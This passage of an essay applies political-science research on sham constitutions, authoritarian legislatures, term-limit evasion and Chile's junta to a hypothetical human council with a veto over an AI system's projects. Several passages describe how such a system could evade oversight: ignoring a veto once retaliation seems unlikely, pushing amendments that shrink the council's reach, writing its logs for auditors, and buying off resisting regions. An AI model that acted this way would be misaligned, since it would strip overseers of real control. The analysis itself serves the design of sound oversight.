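The evidence on sham constitutions strongly supports the view that a written promise is not proof of conduct. It is less direct about procedural rights, because most of the rights measured are not procedural. Of Law and Versteeg's 15 rights, the most clearly procedural are the right to vote, the right to a fair trial and habeas corpus, which lets a prisoner have a court decide whether his detention is lawful. None of the 14 rules in the newer database gives anyone a vote, a veto or a hearing. Judicial independence and equality before the law come closest, since they affect how fair a hearing will be.

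Most of the other rights resemble outcome guarantees, such as the promise that nobody will be tortured. A sceptic who cites North Korea's guarantee of free speech shows that governments break promises of every kind when nobody can stop them, but not that they break procedural promises more often or that those breaches are harder to detect.

A council veto is also used less often than most constitutional rights. People speak, worship and travel every day, so experts can rate a government's conduct every year. After a year without a veto, there would be no such conduct to rate.

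### Rights with organisations behind them

Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg's 2020 book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* reaches a more qualified conclusion than the simplest form of the sceptical view, which implies that written rights make no difference. According to *Our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell*, a post about the book on the blog Summary, Judgment, Chilton and Versteeg found that constitutional rights to unionise, to form political parties and to freedom of religion were associated with better outcomes, but that rights to free speech, free movement, education and healthcare, and bans on torture, were not.

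They argue that adding a right to a constitution is rarely enough to change what the government does, because the government has a near-monopoly on force. Unions, parties and churches have members, money and leaders who would lose their positions if the government closed the organisation. They can hire lawyers, call strikes and warn their members of a threat. A prisoner facing torture usually has no comparable group already organised to defend him.

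The finding is a correlation, and countries with strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. The division between the two groups of rights is also debatable. Newspapers have the staff, money and motive to defend free speech, yet free speech is among the rights for which constitutional protection showed no measurable benefit. One answer is that most people exercise free speech individually, while forming a union requires a group.

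If this explanation is right, whether a veto is honoured depends partly on who holds it. A right of every affected resident to object to a dam would be like free speech, held by thousands of people who have never met. A standing council with a budget, engineers and a public following would be more like a union. Drafters could therefore make a veto more likely to be honoured by creating a body that can defend it, even if they can't strengthen its wording.

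### Long lists of rights

Many drafters have responded to broken constitutional promises by adding more rights. *Three trends in constitutional rights protection*, from Summary, Judgment, reports that the average number of rights in a national constitution rose from 20 in 1946 to 42 in 2016. Governments' average human rights records also improved slowly over much of this period, so the worldwide trends give no sign that longer lists of rights do harm, but comparisons between countries suggest that they do.

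In their working paper *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) compared the number of rights in each constitution, out of a possible 102, with a score for how well the government protected human rights in practice. Their data cover up to 198 countries from 1946 to 2018. A country at the 90th percentile for number of rights had a human rights score about half a standard deviation lower than one at the 10th percentile.

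People in countries with a history of abuse may simply demand longer lists of rights, so Chilton and Versteeg also looked at what happened within countries after 96 new constitutions came into force. After adoption, human rights scores were about a third of a standard deviation lower under the quarter of these constitutions with the most rights than under the other three quarters. This design accounts for lasting differences between countries, but a government already planning a crackdown might have chosen a long list to disguise it. Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that they cannot show that the extra rights caused the decline.

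A long list of constitutional rights could make violations more likely in two ways. A government with a limited budget can't fulfil every right, so it has to choose among them, and people may come to treat the whole list as aspirations. Rights also conflict, and the more there are, the easier it is to justify violating one in the name of another. Citizens may then find it harder to agree that a violation has occurred, which would make them less likely to protest together.

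Russia is Chilton and Versteeg's main example. Its 1993 constitution was liberal and among the quarter of constitutions with the most rights. They report that after Vladimir Putin came to power, he invoked freedom of religion, human dignity and the protection of children and families to restrict free speech and undermine gender equality. A government with fewer rights to invoke might have found other excuses, so the case shows how a government can use some rights to restrict others, but not how much difference the long list of rights made.

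The outcome may depend on whether anyone can settle these conflicts. Chilton and Versteeg point to courts that require a government to show that it limited a right for a legitimate reason and no more than necessary. Scholars often describe Germany's postwar constitution as working this way. Few voters seem to worry about the problem. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 people before Chile's 2022 referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Most planned to reject the draft, as the country later did, but respondents still thought more rights were better.

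Gutmann and colleagues found no such pattern. The number of promises had a slight positive correlation with compliance (0.15), and they concluded that making many promises is not in itself detrimental. The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the researchers counted different rights. Gutmann and colleagues counted only 14 basic rules, so a long list in their data contains most of the classic liberties. Chilton and Versteeg counted 102, including many social and economic rights that governments can set against those liberties. Also, one study measured whether governments kept the promises they had made, and the other measured how well they treated people overall.

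An agreement with an AI system could have the same problem. Suppose it gave people a veto over large projects, exercised through a council, as well as rights to cheap electricity, flood protection and rapid economic development. If the council vetoed a dam, the system could argue that stopping would violate the other three rights, and some of the public might agree. The drafters could avoid this by stating that the veto prevails over every other term, but they would then have to accept that the council could block a dam that would have saved lives.

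### Term limits

A limit on how long a president may serve is a better test of procedural terms than a list of liberties. It determines who may hold power and for how long, whatever the results of the president's policies, and anyone can easily check when his time is up. Complying can also mean that a president gives up power he wants to keep.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) examines presidents who have reached their term limits since 2000. About a third tried to stay on, most often by amending the constitution. Others persuaded a court to reinterpret the limit or installed a loyal successor. None ignored the constitution outright. When attempts failed, it was usually because of popular resistance and rarely because of a court.

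Presidents in Russia and Bolivia both got around constitutional term limits. In 2008 Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms, became prime minister while his ally Dmitry Medvedev served as president, and returned to the presidency in 2012. In Bolivia, voters rejected an amendment in 2016 that would have let President Evo Morales run again. The constitutional court ruled the next year that the term limit violated politicians' right to stand for office, and Morales ran in 2019. The court used one right to defeat another, much as Chilton and Versteeg describe.

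These findings partly support the view that procedural terms are easy to verify. Everyone in Bolivia knew, without a survey or a comparison group, that Morales was trying to stay beyond his term limit. Term limits also seem to have had some force, since about two thirds of the presidents left without a struggle, though some may have been tired of the job or expected to lose the next election. Even those who tried to stay took the trouble to find a legal route.

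That legal route makes the breach harder to establish. If a president amends the constitution by the correct procedure and then serves a third term, a score that compares conduct with the current text would show no gap. Gutmann and colleagues deliberately let the standard change whenever a country changes its text. The inspector of the AI system's agreement would have the same problem if the system persuaded people to raise the size above which projects need the council's approval. She would find every project in order, and would notice what the council had lost only if she also compared the system's conduct with the original agreement and knew who had proposed the amendment and why.

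### Autocracies that follow their own rules

Sham constitutions show that a government can promise good results and not deliver them. Conversely, some governments without free elections follow many of their rules and still treat people badly. Dolan's *Autocracies need better adjectives; try using 'rule-compliant'* rates governments on four kinds of rule: constraints on the executive, the integrity of officials, the rule of law, and the rules that markets need, such as contract enforcement. He leaves out rules on human rights and personal freedoms because they tend to be weak wherever democracy is absent.

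Dolan identifies ten "institutional autocracies", including Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Malaysia. On average, they score 0.44 standard deviations above the world average for following rules, but 0.98 below it for human rights. The 58 autocracies with weak states and poor compliance average 0.90 standard deviations below the world average for following rules and 0.84 below it for human rights. The autocracies that follow their rules therefore have a slightly worse human rights record, on average, than those that mostly ignore them.

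A few of the ten governments score below the world average on constraints on the executive, the kind of rule closest to a veto, but make up for it with higher scores on other rules. The ratings also depend heavily on which rules the researcher chooses. Rwanda scores +0.61 on Dolan's rules, higher than the average for the ten, but Gutmann and colleagues place it among the five worst countries in the world for constitutional compliance in the 2010s. Both ratings could be fair, because a government may enforce contracts and punish corrupt officials while it breaks its constitutional promises of free speech and assembly.

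A trader in such a country still benefits when officials apply the rules consistently. Gutmann and colleagues note that compliance makes a government's conduct predictable and its promises credible, to some extent regardless of the law's content. But a journalist gains little from knowing exactly which article will put her in prison. Likewise, people could plan around an AI system that obeyed every veto, but still lose their fishing coast to a port the council had approved.

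## The view that formal approval can hide real influence: evidence from legislatures under dictatorship

Most dictatorships with a legislature put new laws to a vote, as their rules require. *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* (Williamson and Magaloni, 2020) used V-Dem's expert ratings to examine about 3,700 yearly observations of authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010. The rules required the legislature's approval in more than 80% of them, and governments always or usually followed the requirement in more than 90%. But legislators had paid staff with policy expertise in just under a third, and strong committees that shaped policy were rare.

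Researchers who have followed individual bills through legislatures under dictatorship have found that the votes can hide real influence over the law, even though a dictator gives up little by holding a vote he knows he will win. It is harder to establish whose influence it is.

### The rubber stamp as a testable claim

*Rethinking ‘Rubber Stamps’* (Noble, 2015), a doctoral thesis on Russia's lower house, the State Duma, treats the insult "rubber stamp" as a testable model. If legislators simply do what the government wants, all its bills should pass quickly and without amendment. A bill that fails, stalls or is amended is evidence against the model, at least in its strict form.

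Political scientists usually test the first prediction with a box score:

box score = government bills passed ÷ government bills introduced

In *Political Prowess or “Lady Luck”?*, Saiegh calculated box scores for 39 countries, most of them democracies, between 1946 and 2000. On average, governments got 74.2% of their bills passed. The lowest score was 9.8%, in Brazil in the mid-1950s, while governments in Canada, Ireland and Bangladesh each had at least one year in which every bill passed. In *LawMaking*, Saiegh (2014) used a larger sample of 52 countries and again found that about three quarters of government bills passed. Prime ministers whose party alone held a majority averaged 88%, and presidents averaged between 62% and 70%, depending on their support in the legislature.

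Figures for dictatorships are scarcer. Noble extracted the authoritarian cases from the dataset behind Saiegh's *Patterns of Statutory Policy Making Around the World* (2011), which gave him 92 yearly scores from 14 regimes. The scores range from roughly 70% to 100%, which suggests that even dictators do not always get their bills passed.

The figures are also unreliable. Saiegh acknowledged that rulers who win every vote may not publish the totals, so the most obedient legislatures may be missing from the data. Noble found that the score of 84% for Russia in the late 1990s was wrong because it covered only the president's bills, and only those the Duma had considered.

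### What coin-flipping legislators would produce

To judge whether an average of 74% was high or low, Saiegh compared it with what chance would produce. If every legislator flipped a coin, about half of all bills would pass. He then assumed, slightly more realistically, that the leader of the government always wants what most of his own party wants. In a legislature of three with one member from the leader's party, that member loses only if both of the others vote the opposite way, which happens one time in four. The leader therefore gets his way 75% of the time, even though every legislator votes at random.

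Saiegh simulated 5,000 such votes in a 100-member legislature for each size of the leader's party and compared the results with real box scores.

| Seats held by the leader's party, of 100 | Success rate with coin-flipping legislators | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63% | 65% |
| 30 | 69% | 66% |
| 45 | 74% | 75% |
| 60 | 80% | 85% |
| 70 | 82% | 90% |

The match is close, except for the largest parties, whose leaders did better than chance. The match depends partly on how the model is built. If a bill had to survive one round of coin flips in committee and another on the floor, a leader with 45 seats would succeed only 55% of the time, far below the actual 75%. The averages also cover large differences between governments. The governments of Ecuador in 1990–91 and Belgium in 1995–96 had similar shares of the seats, but Ecuador's passed less than 30% of its bills and Belgium's more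 than two thirds.

Saiegh concludes that leaders can't fully predict how legislators will vote, because legislators have to weigh their party's wishes against those of their constituents and their own convictions. He doesn't believe that they vote at random. But random voting and a careful study of every bill that led legislators to reject the worst quarter could both produce a box score of 75%, so the pass rate alone can't distinguish them.

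A perfect record of passing government bills is just as ambiguous, since a government may propose only what it expects legislators to accept. A bill is defeated only if legislators are able to refuse it and the government has misjudged them. In March 2003 Turkey's leaders asked parliament to let 62,000 American troops into the country. A straw poll that day had found only about 50 opponents among the governing party's more than 300 members. The vote was 264 to 251 in favour, but the constitution required a majority of those present, and 19 abstentions left the proposal short. With a better count, the leaders might have postponed the vote, and the voting record would not have shown that parliament could refuse.

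In Saiegh's data, Britain's parliament passed an average of 96% of the government's bills, well within the range for the 14 authoritarian regimes. So you can't tell from a pass rate whether a parliament supports a government it could remove or is afraid to oppose it.

### Budgets that change and laws that stall

The other two predictions, that bills pass unamended and that they pass quickly, are often wrong. In an article for The Conversation, Noble describes data that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collected on budgets in 33 non-democracies. Of the states that supplied figures, about three quarters reported that spending totals rose or fell while the budget was before the legislature. These figures are self-reported, and governments willing to answer such a survey may be more open than the rest, so the true share could be lower.

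Noble also compared the original and final texts of 837 bills that were submitted by the Russian president or government and became law between 2008 and 2013, and found that they were usually amended. One bill entered the Duma in June 2013 as two pages on aircraft registration. By October it was a 65-page document that dealt with complex points of tax law.

The full session of China's National People's Congress has never voted down a bill, as the political scientist Rory Truex has pointed out. But his research on delay in the Chinese legislature suggests that the process before the vote is less orderly. Williamson and Magaloni report his finding that government bodies fought over their areas of authority in food policy, and his argument that sudden public attention to an issue can affect whether the regime settles it. If opponents can hold a bill back for years, an observer can learn from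 the eventual unanimous vote only that the dispute has ended.

### Two bills under military rule

Pass rates and amendment counts can both fail to show what happened to a bill. *Legislating with the autocrat?* (Bonvecchi and Simison, 2026) describes two bills that show this.

In March 1979 the government of General Jorge Rafael Videla, Argentina's dictator, proposed to overhaul how the central government shared revenue with the provinces. Under the regime's own rules, the bill went to the Legislative Advisory Commission, a body the dictatorship had created and staffed with military officers. The provincial governors, also military officers appointed by the regime, opposed the bill and told the commission so in meetings and letters. In its final report the commission rejected a crucial element of the bill. The government dropped it, and the resulting law differed significantly from the original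 proposal.

In November 1957 the government of Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, proposed a bill to overhaul the central government's rules on taxes and spending. The bill went to the Cortes, the Spanish legislature, as the regime's rules required, and members proposed 44 amendments. Franco rejected most of them, and the bill became law essentially as his government had written it.

Both bills passed, so a count of bills passed would treat them equally. A tally of proposed amendments would be misleading, since it would make the Cortes look like the more assertive body. Videla's government lost something it wanted, while Franco's lost very little. By that measure, the Argentine government honoured the commission's right to review the bill, while the Spanish government came close to merely performing the procedure. The Argentine result is surprising because the commission had no elected members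 and no opposition party.

### Revisers, notaries and factions

Bonvecchi and Simison explain the difference by the factions inside each regime. In their account, factions that are united and well embedded in the regime can stop their partners from imposing decisions on them, and the legislature becomes one of the places where they do so. Divided or poorly embedded factions have to accept what the dictator decides. Their book, *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism* (2026), distinguishes three types of legislature on this basis:

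- A reviser legislature amends and rejects a significant share of the government's bills, and can block or reverse policies that the dictator prefers. It occurs where factions are balanced.
- A notary legislature may amend bills but rarely rejects them. It occurs where one side dominates.
- An oscillating legislature moves between these extremes, because the balance of factions is unstable.

The evidence comes from archives, biographies and oral histories of three dictatorships: Argentina from 1976 to 1983, Spain from 1943 to 1976, and Brazil from 1964 to 1985. Three regimes are too few to establish a general law, but the distinction is not limited to them. *Contested or established?* (Wilson and Woldense, 2019) similarly separates dictatorships in which institutions constrain the leader from those in which he has almost complete control.

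On this theory, the commission's formal powers explain only part of what happened in 1979. The governors mattered because they were powerful officers whom Videla could not easily ignore. This brings the theory close to the claim that institutions only reflect who holds power. But the commission still gave the governors a place to object before the bill became law, and its report led to a change in the text in response to their letters.

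The theory is discouraging for the council, because an AI system that pursued a single set of goals would have no factions, and so no insider with a reason to take the council's side. The council might have better prospects if several AI systems, or several companies, had to agree on each project. One of them might then use the council's review to stop a port that another wanted, as the Argentine governors used the commission.

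### When legislators are bystanders

Noble accepts that bills change in authoritarian legislatures but doubts that legislators usually make the changes. In his account, the government is divided. Ministers who lost an argument in cabinet, or never heard about a proposal until it reached parliament, use the legislative stage to reopen the decision. Sometimes the government introduces a bill in a hurry and finishes negotiating afterwards. Legislators can remain completely obedient and vote for whatever the ministers finally agree on.

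His main example is a Russian bill on treason. On 21 September 2012 the Duma approved it on first reading by 449 votes to none. The Federal Security Service (FSB) had drafted the bill, which widened the definition of treason by changing "external security" to "security". The second and third readings took place three minutes apart on 23 October, with more than 80% of deputies in favour each time. Vladimir Putin signed it on 12 November, despite appeals from human rights campaigners.

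These votes alone would suggest that the legislature was a rubber stamp. The government had introduced the bill in December 2008, almost four years before its first reading, and the text changed by 37% at the second reading, as measured by word frequencies. An observer who also knew about the delay and the changes might conclude that deputies had resisted a repressive law and won concessions.

Noble found that this was also wrong. Then-President Dmitry Medvedev's office had blocked the bill in January 2009 because its wording could be interpreted too broadly. The bill moved again only after Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. The amendments made it harsher, for example by adding an aggravating circumstance for taking secrets abroad. Noble suggests that the FSB wrote that amendment to update its old draft. One of the deputies who sponsored the amendment was a former FSB officer, though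 Noble admits that this is limited evidence.

The same doubt applies to bills that fail. Earlier research treated every failed government bill as a defeat by the legislature, which Noble compares to treating every death as a murder. A government can abandon a bill because it has changed its mind or put the same policy into another bill. In Britain, for example, the Banking Bill (No. 2) failed without any opposition from Parliament. It was part of a procedure to speed up scrutiny, and an identical bill became law.

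A case from Vietnam is less clear. In 2010 the National Assembly voted down a plan for a $56 billion high-speed railway between Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. A deputy who had criticised the plan called the vote a watershed and a sign of growing independence. But the transport minister, who had reportedly staked his prestige on the railway, said he was not sad to lose. The vote is consistent with two explanations: he may have been saving face after a real defeat, or the leadership may have lost interest in an expensive project and let the assembly reject it.

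Noble argues that his explanation is simpler because it accounts for failed and amended bills without assuming that legislators in dictatorships are independent. Opposition parties rarely have enough seats to block anything. In one dataset of authoritarian legislatures, the ruling party held less than three quarters of the seats in only 17% of cases. But simplicity is only a reason to consider an explanation first, and members of the ruling party sometimes have their own reasons to rebel. A study of Brazil's military dictatorship, cited by Noble, found that legislators paid more attention to local voters when the regime became less popular, even though the army might punish them for it.

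The Argentine case partly fits both accounts. The members of the commission were serving officers, and so were the governors who lobbied them, so the dispute was between parts of the regime, as Noble would expect. Yet the commission wrote a report that rejected part of the government's bill, and the government gave way, so the commission did more than ratify a deal between ministers. When legislators themselves belong to powerful factions, it is hard to distinguish an influential legislature from a divided government.

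### Finding out whose influence it was

A change to a text therefore doesn't show who caused it. Suppose the AI system submits a plan for a dam, the council raises concerns about a village, and the final plan puts the dam ten kilometres upstream. The log would record an amendment after an objection. But the system might have moved the dam anyway, because its own survey had since found unstable rock at the first site.

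Noble's research suggests how to tell the two explanations apart. If legislators defeated a bill, he would expect hostile committee reports, criticism on the floor and in the press, and a government that kept supporting the bill until it lost. If the government was behind the failure, he would expect little hostility from legislators and a point when the government withdrew its support. The table extends this reasoning to the four signs of influence that remain useful after excluding the simple pass rate.

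| Sign | Evidence that the legislature mattered | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The government backed the bill until the vote and did not revive it | The government had lost interest, or passed the same policy in another bill |
| Amendment by an identifiable author | The author had no tie to the government, which had opposed the change | A ministry wrote the amendment and a friendly legislator submitted it |
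| Delay | A committee held the bill back while the government pressed for a vote | One part of the government blocked another |
| Withdrawal | The government gave up after a critical report or a count of votes | The government's own aims had changed |

The name on an amendment does not reliably show who wrote it. Williamson and Magaloni describe research by Lü and colleagues on education policy in China, which found that powerful agencies recruit weak legislators as proxies. The legislators form coalitions, draft proposals that reflect the agencies' aims, and submit them as their own. The legislature is a rubber stamp in that the leadership controls the outcome, but the proposals can change policy by showing the leadership how strongly the agencies feel. Investigators therefore need to know who drafted a proposal and who would have benefited from it.

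Timing helps to rule out some explanations. If a government changes its position before legislators object, their objection can't be the cause unless the government saw it coming. If the change comes a week after a hostile committee report, the report is a plausible cause, although a minister may have complained in private the same week. Russia's treason bill moved forward in 2012, and Putin's return to the presidency explains that timing better than anything that happened in the Duma.

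Archives can show what the parties said to each other at the time. Bonvecchi and Simison learned from surviving records of the Argentine dictatorship that governors lobbied the commission. Researchers studying a regime still in power have to rely on published drafts, transcripts, press reports and anonymous interviews. Noble spent two years in Moscow and spoke to Duma and government staff, but could not establish for certain who wrote the amendment on state secrets.

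An AI system might keep a much fuller record of its deliberations than any ministry does. The agreement could require it to log when it first considered moving the dam, which reasons it weighed, and whether it had chosen the new site before the council objected. But the system would know that auditors would read the log. The governors' letters are useful evidence partly because the governors wrote them to win an argument, not to persuade a historian that the commission had power. Auditors would therefore want records that the system had needed for its own work, such as survey data and dated engineering drawings, and copies of them that it could not alter.

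Even if Noble is right that legislators are often bystanders, the procedure can still affect the law. Williamson and Magaloni describe a Russian bill on tax crimes that Putin sent to the Duma himself after the government had rejected it. Because the bill had to go through committees and votes, ministers found out that he supported it, and they slowed it down and had it amended. The deputies may have contributed only the delay. A rule that the AI system must submit its plans 30 days before it builds could help in the same way, by alerting a coastal city or a rival system that had the means to object. That would be a good reason to keep the rule, but it would not prove that the council's own decision had any influence.

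### Free votes that cannot change policy

Before Beijing overhauled Hong Kong's Legislative Council in 2021, opposition members could sit in it, criticise the government and vote against it, but the rules restricted which bills any member could introduce. Under the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, members could not introduce bills on public spending or the political structure, and they needed written consent from the chief executive, who heads the government, for any bill relating to government policy.

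The voting rules also favoured the government. From 2012 the council had 70 members, half representing geographical districts and half representing "functional constituencies", most of which were professions and business sectors. A government bill needed only a majority of the members present, or 36 votes if everyone attended. A bill, motion or amendment from an individual member needed a majority in each half. If everyone attended, an individual member's amendment supported by all 35 geographical members and 17 functional members would fail with 52 of the 70 votes, because it needed 18 functional members.

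A researcher who asked whether members could speak and vote freely would therefore have missed the main limit on their influence. The record would contain few successful amendments by members, but that would not show that most of them agreed with the government.

Members had more power to reject proposals than to make them. In June 2015 the government asked the council to approve a new method for choosing the chief executive, which required the support of two thirds of all members, or 47 votes. Most of the government's supporters walked out before the vote, and the proposal lost by 28 votes to eight. It would have failed even if they had stayed, because the 28 opponents left at most 42 possible votes in favour. The chief executive's election in 2017 used the old method. This was a clear rejection, because the government wanted the proposal, the opponents voted by name, and the two-thirds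 rule allowed them to block it.

The agreement with the AI system could weaken the council's veto through a rule that looks equally technical. Suppose a veto needed a majority in each of two groups of members, and one group consisted of contractors who made their living from the projects. Even if all the members could speak and vote freely and the AI system obeyed every veto that passed, the contractors could block a veto of the dam that a majority of the whole council wanted.

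## The view that procedures hold only while power backs them

A political realist would want to know what the AI system stands to lose by ignoring a veto. On the realist view, a bound party keeps to a procedure as long as breaking it would cost more than keeping it, so people should measure that cost instead of studying the procedure. Let g be what the system gains by building a vetoed dam, c the loss that people could inflict on it in return, and q the chance that they would do so. A system that cares only about its own gains and losses stops building if

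q × c > g

Suppose the dam is worth 10 to the system, and the council could shut down equipment worth 50. If the system puts the chance of a shutdown at 30%, its expected loss from building is 15, so it obeys. A year later it has spare equipment and would lose only 20 in a shutdown. Its expected loss falls to 6, so it builds the dam. The agreement's wording hasn't changed, and the log shows perfect compliance up to that day.

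A veto that the system obeys out of fear is still honoured, because the council's decision changes what gets built. But the realist argues that it will be honoured only while the fear lasts. She would therefore ask how much people could withhold of what the system needs, how quickly the system could replace it, and whether people would dare to act.

It is hard to measure what a system would lose by breaking a rule, because the loss that matters is the one it expects, and it may have alternatives it has not disclosed. The argument can also become circular. If someone infers from every kept rule that power must have backed it, and from every broken rule that power was missing, no evidence could contradict her theory. To test it, she has to estimate the loss from a breach before she knows whether one will happen.

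### Institutions as a by-product of power

The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky made the realist case about dictatorships in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2014), a review of three books that credited ruling parties and similar institutions with real effects. He described two critical traditions that treat such institutions as "epiphenomenal", meaning that they reflect deeper relations of power and interest. If rulers create institutions to suit themselves, they can also change them when they stop being useful, so it is hard to see how the institutions constrain anyone.

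His example is Malaysia, where the opposition deprived the ruling coalition of its supermajority in parliament in the 1969 election. After ethnic riots in Kuala Lumpur, the executive declared a state of emergency and closed parliament. It reopened parliament in 1971, once it had absorbed an important opposition party into a new and larger coalition. An observer in either 1968 or 1972 would have seen a working legislature, but could not have learned from its procedures what the government would do when it lost control of the votes.

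*Political Institutions Do Not Constrain* (Pepinsky 2024), an essay on American politics, quotes the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle: "Institutions are constraints except when decisive coalitions decide they are not." One explanation for why rules usually hold, from research on the US Congress, is that a majority that could rewrite them to get its way holds back because its members fear a later majority would rewrite them again. Pepinsky finds this unsatisfying, because the politicians made the structure that is supposed to restrain them. It also gives the council little comfort, because a majority in Congress may respect the rules if it expects to be in the minority one day, but an AI system that expects to keep growing stronger has no such reason.

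Pepinsky (2014) points out in *Authoritarianism* that institutions have the advantage of being observable, and doesn't conclude that researchers should stop studying them. Anyone can find out whether a country has a legislature and compare that country with its neighbours. But the underlying conflicts differ from one regime to the next, and nobody has found a good way to classify them. A realist who tells the council to ignore the procedure and measure the balance of power is asking it to replace something it can observe with something it may only be able to guess at.

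### Institutions that hand power to someone else

Meng (2020), in *Constraining Dictatorship*, agrees that many institutions under dictatorship constrain nobody, but argues that others are real constraints. Between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time, and 93% of autocracies had a constitution. Yet 44% of leadership changes in autocracies were not peaceful. Since nearly all these regimes had the usual institutions, having them can't explain why some regimes lasted and others collapsed.

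Meng compares Guinea under Ahmed Sékou Touré with Tanzania under Julius Nyerere. Both countries had a single ruling party, an assembly that met regularly and elections on schedule. When Touré died in 1984, the army seized power, disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution. Nyerere retired after the 1985 election and handed over power peacefully, and his party has governed since.

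According to Meng, the main difference was that Tanzania's rules gave other people power of their own. The constitution named the vice president as successor if the president died, and presidents seldom replaced their vice presidents. Touré left the succession unclear. He had no defence minister for more than half of his time in office, and those he appointed lasted less than three years on average. A vice president or defence minister who stays in office can build a following and use the state's resources. The post also marks that person as the one to rally around if the president breaks his promises to the rest of the elite.

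A weak leader may have no choice but to share power, and the appointments would then reflect the balance of power, as Pepinsky's critics of institutions would say. Meng partly addresses this by comparing weak leaders with one another. In her data on 46 sub-Saharan African countries from 1960 to 2010, initially weak leaders who created such constraints were less likely to face coup attempts and stayed in office longer than those who did not. But the leaders who shared power may have differed in other ways, such as being better politicians. A leader's time in office also doesn't show how often the constraints stopped him from doing what he wanted.

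If the council had only the right to meet, debate and record its votes, it would resemble Guinea's assembly. To resemble Tanzania's vice presidency, it would need to control resources that the AI system depends on, such as the only stock of a part that wears out in the system's machines. Meng's argument also implies that particular, well-known people should hold these resources, so that others know whom to support in a crisis. The arrangement would work only until the system learned to make the part itself.

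### A clear line helps the weak resist together

The realist's inequality includes q, the chance that people will resist. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), by the political scientist Barry Weingast, implies that the procedure itself may affect q. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If both resist a breach of their rights, the ruler has to back down. If only one resists, it fails and ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. Each group therefore wants to resist only if it expects the other to join in.

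The groups may disagree about what the ruler is entitled to do, and the ruler can exploit this by attacking one group and sharing the proceeds with the other. Weingast argues that a constitution can help by stating limits that both groups can agree on. In his account of England, the Tories tolerated the Crown's attacks on the Whigs until James II attacked them too. After the revolution of 1688, the two parties agreed on an explicit list of things a monarch could not do.

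A small calculation shows why clarity matters. Suppose five regions can stop the AI system from building a vetoed dam, but only if all five cut off its supplies. A region loses 1 by taking part and gains 3 if the dam is stopped. If p is the chance that the other four take part, a region gains 3p − 1 on average by joining, so it should join only if p is above one third.

Now suppose the other four regions each judge independently whether the system has broken the agreement, and act if they think it has. Under a vague term, such as a duty to take the council's views seriously, each might have a 70% chance of seeing a breach. The chance that all four see one is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the fifth region stays out. Under a ban on pouring concrete after a veto, each might have a 95% chance. The chance that all four see the breach is about 81%, so the fifth region joins. The regions control the same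 supplies in both cases, but all five are likely to act together only under the clear term.

Observability is therefore part of enforcement. A term about a dated, visible step is easier for an inspector to check, and it makes the consequences of a breach more severe because each region knows that the others can see what the inspector sees. This fits the record on term limits, where attempts to stay in office failed mostly because of popular resistance. It also weakens the realist's advice to ignore the procedure, since the consequences the realist wants to measure depend partly on how the procedure is written.

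The argument has limits. The dam may flood only one region, and the system could offer the other four cheap electricity to stay out, much as Weingast's ruler shares the proceeds. They would then resist only if they valued the precedent more than the electricity. More seriously, coordination helps only if the regions are strong enough together to resist. If the system no longer needs their supplies, a clear rule would let everyone agree that it had broken the agreement, but the regions could do nothing about it.

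### Chile under Pinochet

Chile's military dictatorship obeyed some of its own rules even when this meant its leader lost the presidency. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), the political scientist Robert Barros argues that those rules constrained the regime.

The commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police seized power in September 1973 and formed a junta. General Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, soon took over the executive. But the junta kept the power to make laws and amend the constitution, and it had to act unanimously, so each commander had a veto. In Barros's account, the officers adopted such rules to settle relations among themselves and to keep any one of them, including Pinochet, from dominating the others.

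The veto did not protect every commander who held it. In July 1978 Pinochet and the other two members of the junta removed General Gustavo Leigh, the head of the air force and Pinochet's main critic on the junta. A realist would say that Leigh's veto lasted only as long as his colleagues tolerated him. But Pinochet needed the support of the navy and the police to remove him, and Leigh's successor, General Fernando Matthei, had the same veto.

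Chile's 1980 constitution gave Pinochet eight more years as president, followed by a plebiscite in which voters would accept or reject a single candidate chosen by the commanders. It also created a Constitutional Tribunal, which in 1985 reviewed the junta's bill for an electoral court. Under the bill, the court would start work only with the congressional elections due after the plebiscite, and one of the constitution's transitional articles seemed to permit this. The tribunal ruled that the court had to be in place for the plebiscite as well. The junta complied, although the tribunal had no way to force it to.

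The commanders chose Pinochet as the candidate, and on 5 October 1988 about 56% of valid votes went against him. That night, before the government conceded, Matthei told reporters that he believed the opposition had won. According to Matthei's later account, Pinochet asked the commanders for emergency powers and they refused. The opposition won the 1989 election, and Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

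The commanders' power clearly mattered. Matthei could refuse because he commanded the air force, and some of the commanders had already wanted a civilian candidate. As with the factions in Argentina's dictatorship, the rules worked where powerful insiders had a use for them. Pinochet also lost less by his defeat than he might have, because the constitution let him remain commander of the army, which he did until 1998.

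But power alone doesn't explain why the 1988 result was so hard to deny. In 1980 the government had held a plebiscite on the constitution without electoral registers or an independent electoral court, and announced that about two thirds of voters had approved it. Opponents alleged fraud but could not prove how people had voted. In 1988 there were registers, an electoral court and opposition representatives at the polling stations, and the opposition ran its own count. The army, navy, air force and national police each had a seat in the junta both times. The comparison is imperfect because Chile had gone through a severe recession and years of protest in between, and the opposition was much better organised. Still, it supports Weingast's argument, because the procedure made the result plain to everyone at once, including the officers Pinochet would have needed to overturn it.

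The tribunal's ruling also shows how an easy concession can become hard to withdraw. The junta may have accepted the electoral court in 1985 because it expected to win the plebiscite. If so, its compliance then was weak evidence that it would accept defeat. By 1988, however, millions of people had registered to vote and the opposition had prepared to monitor the count, so cheating had become far riskier. A realist who assessed in 1985 what the junta risked by a breach would have missed how much the ruling was about to increase that risk.

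### Would AI systems keep rules with people?

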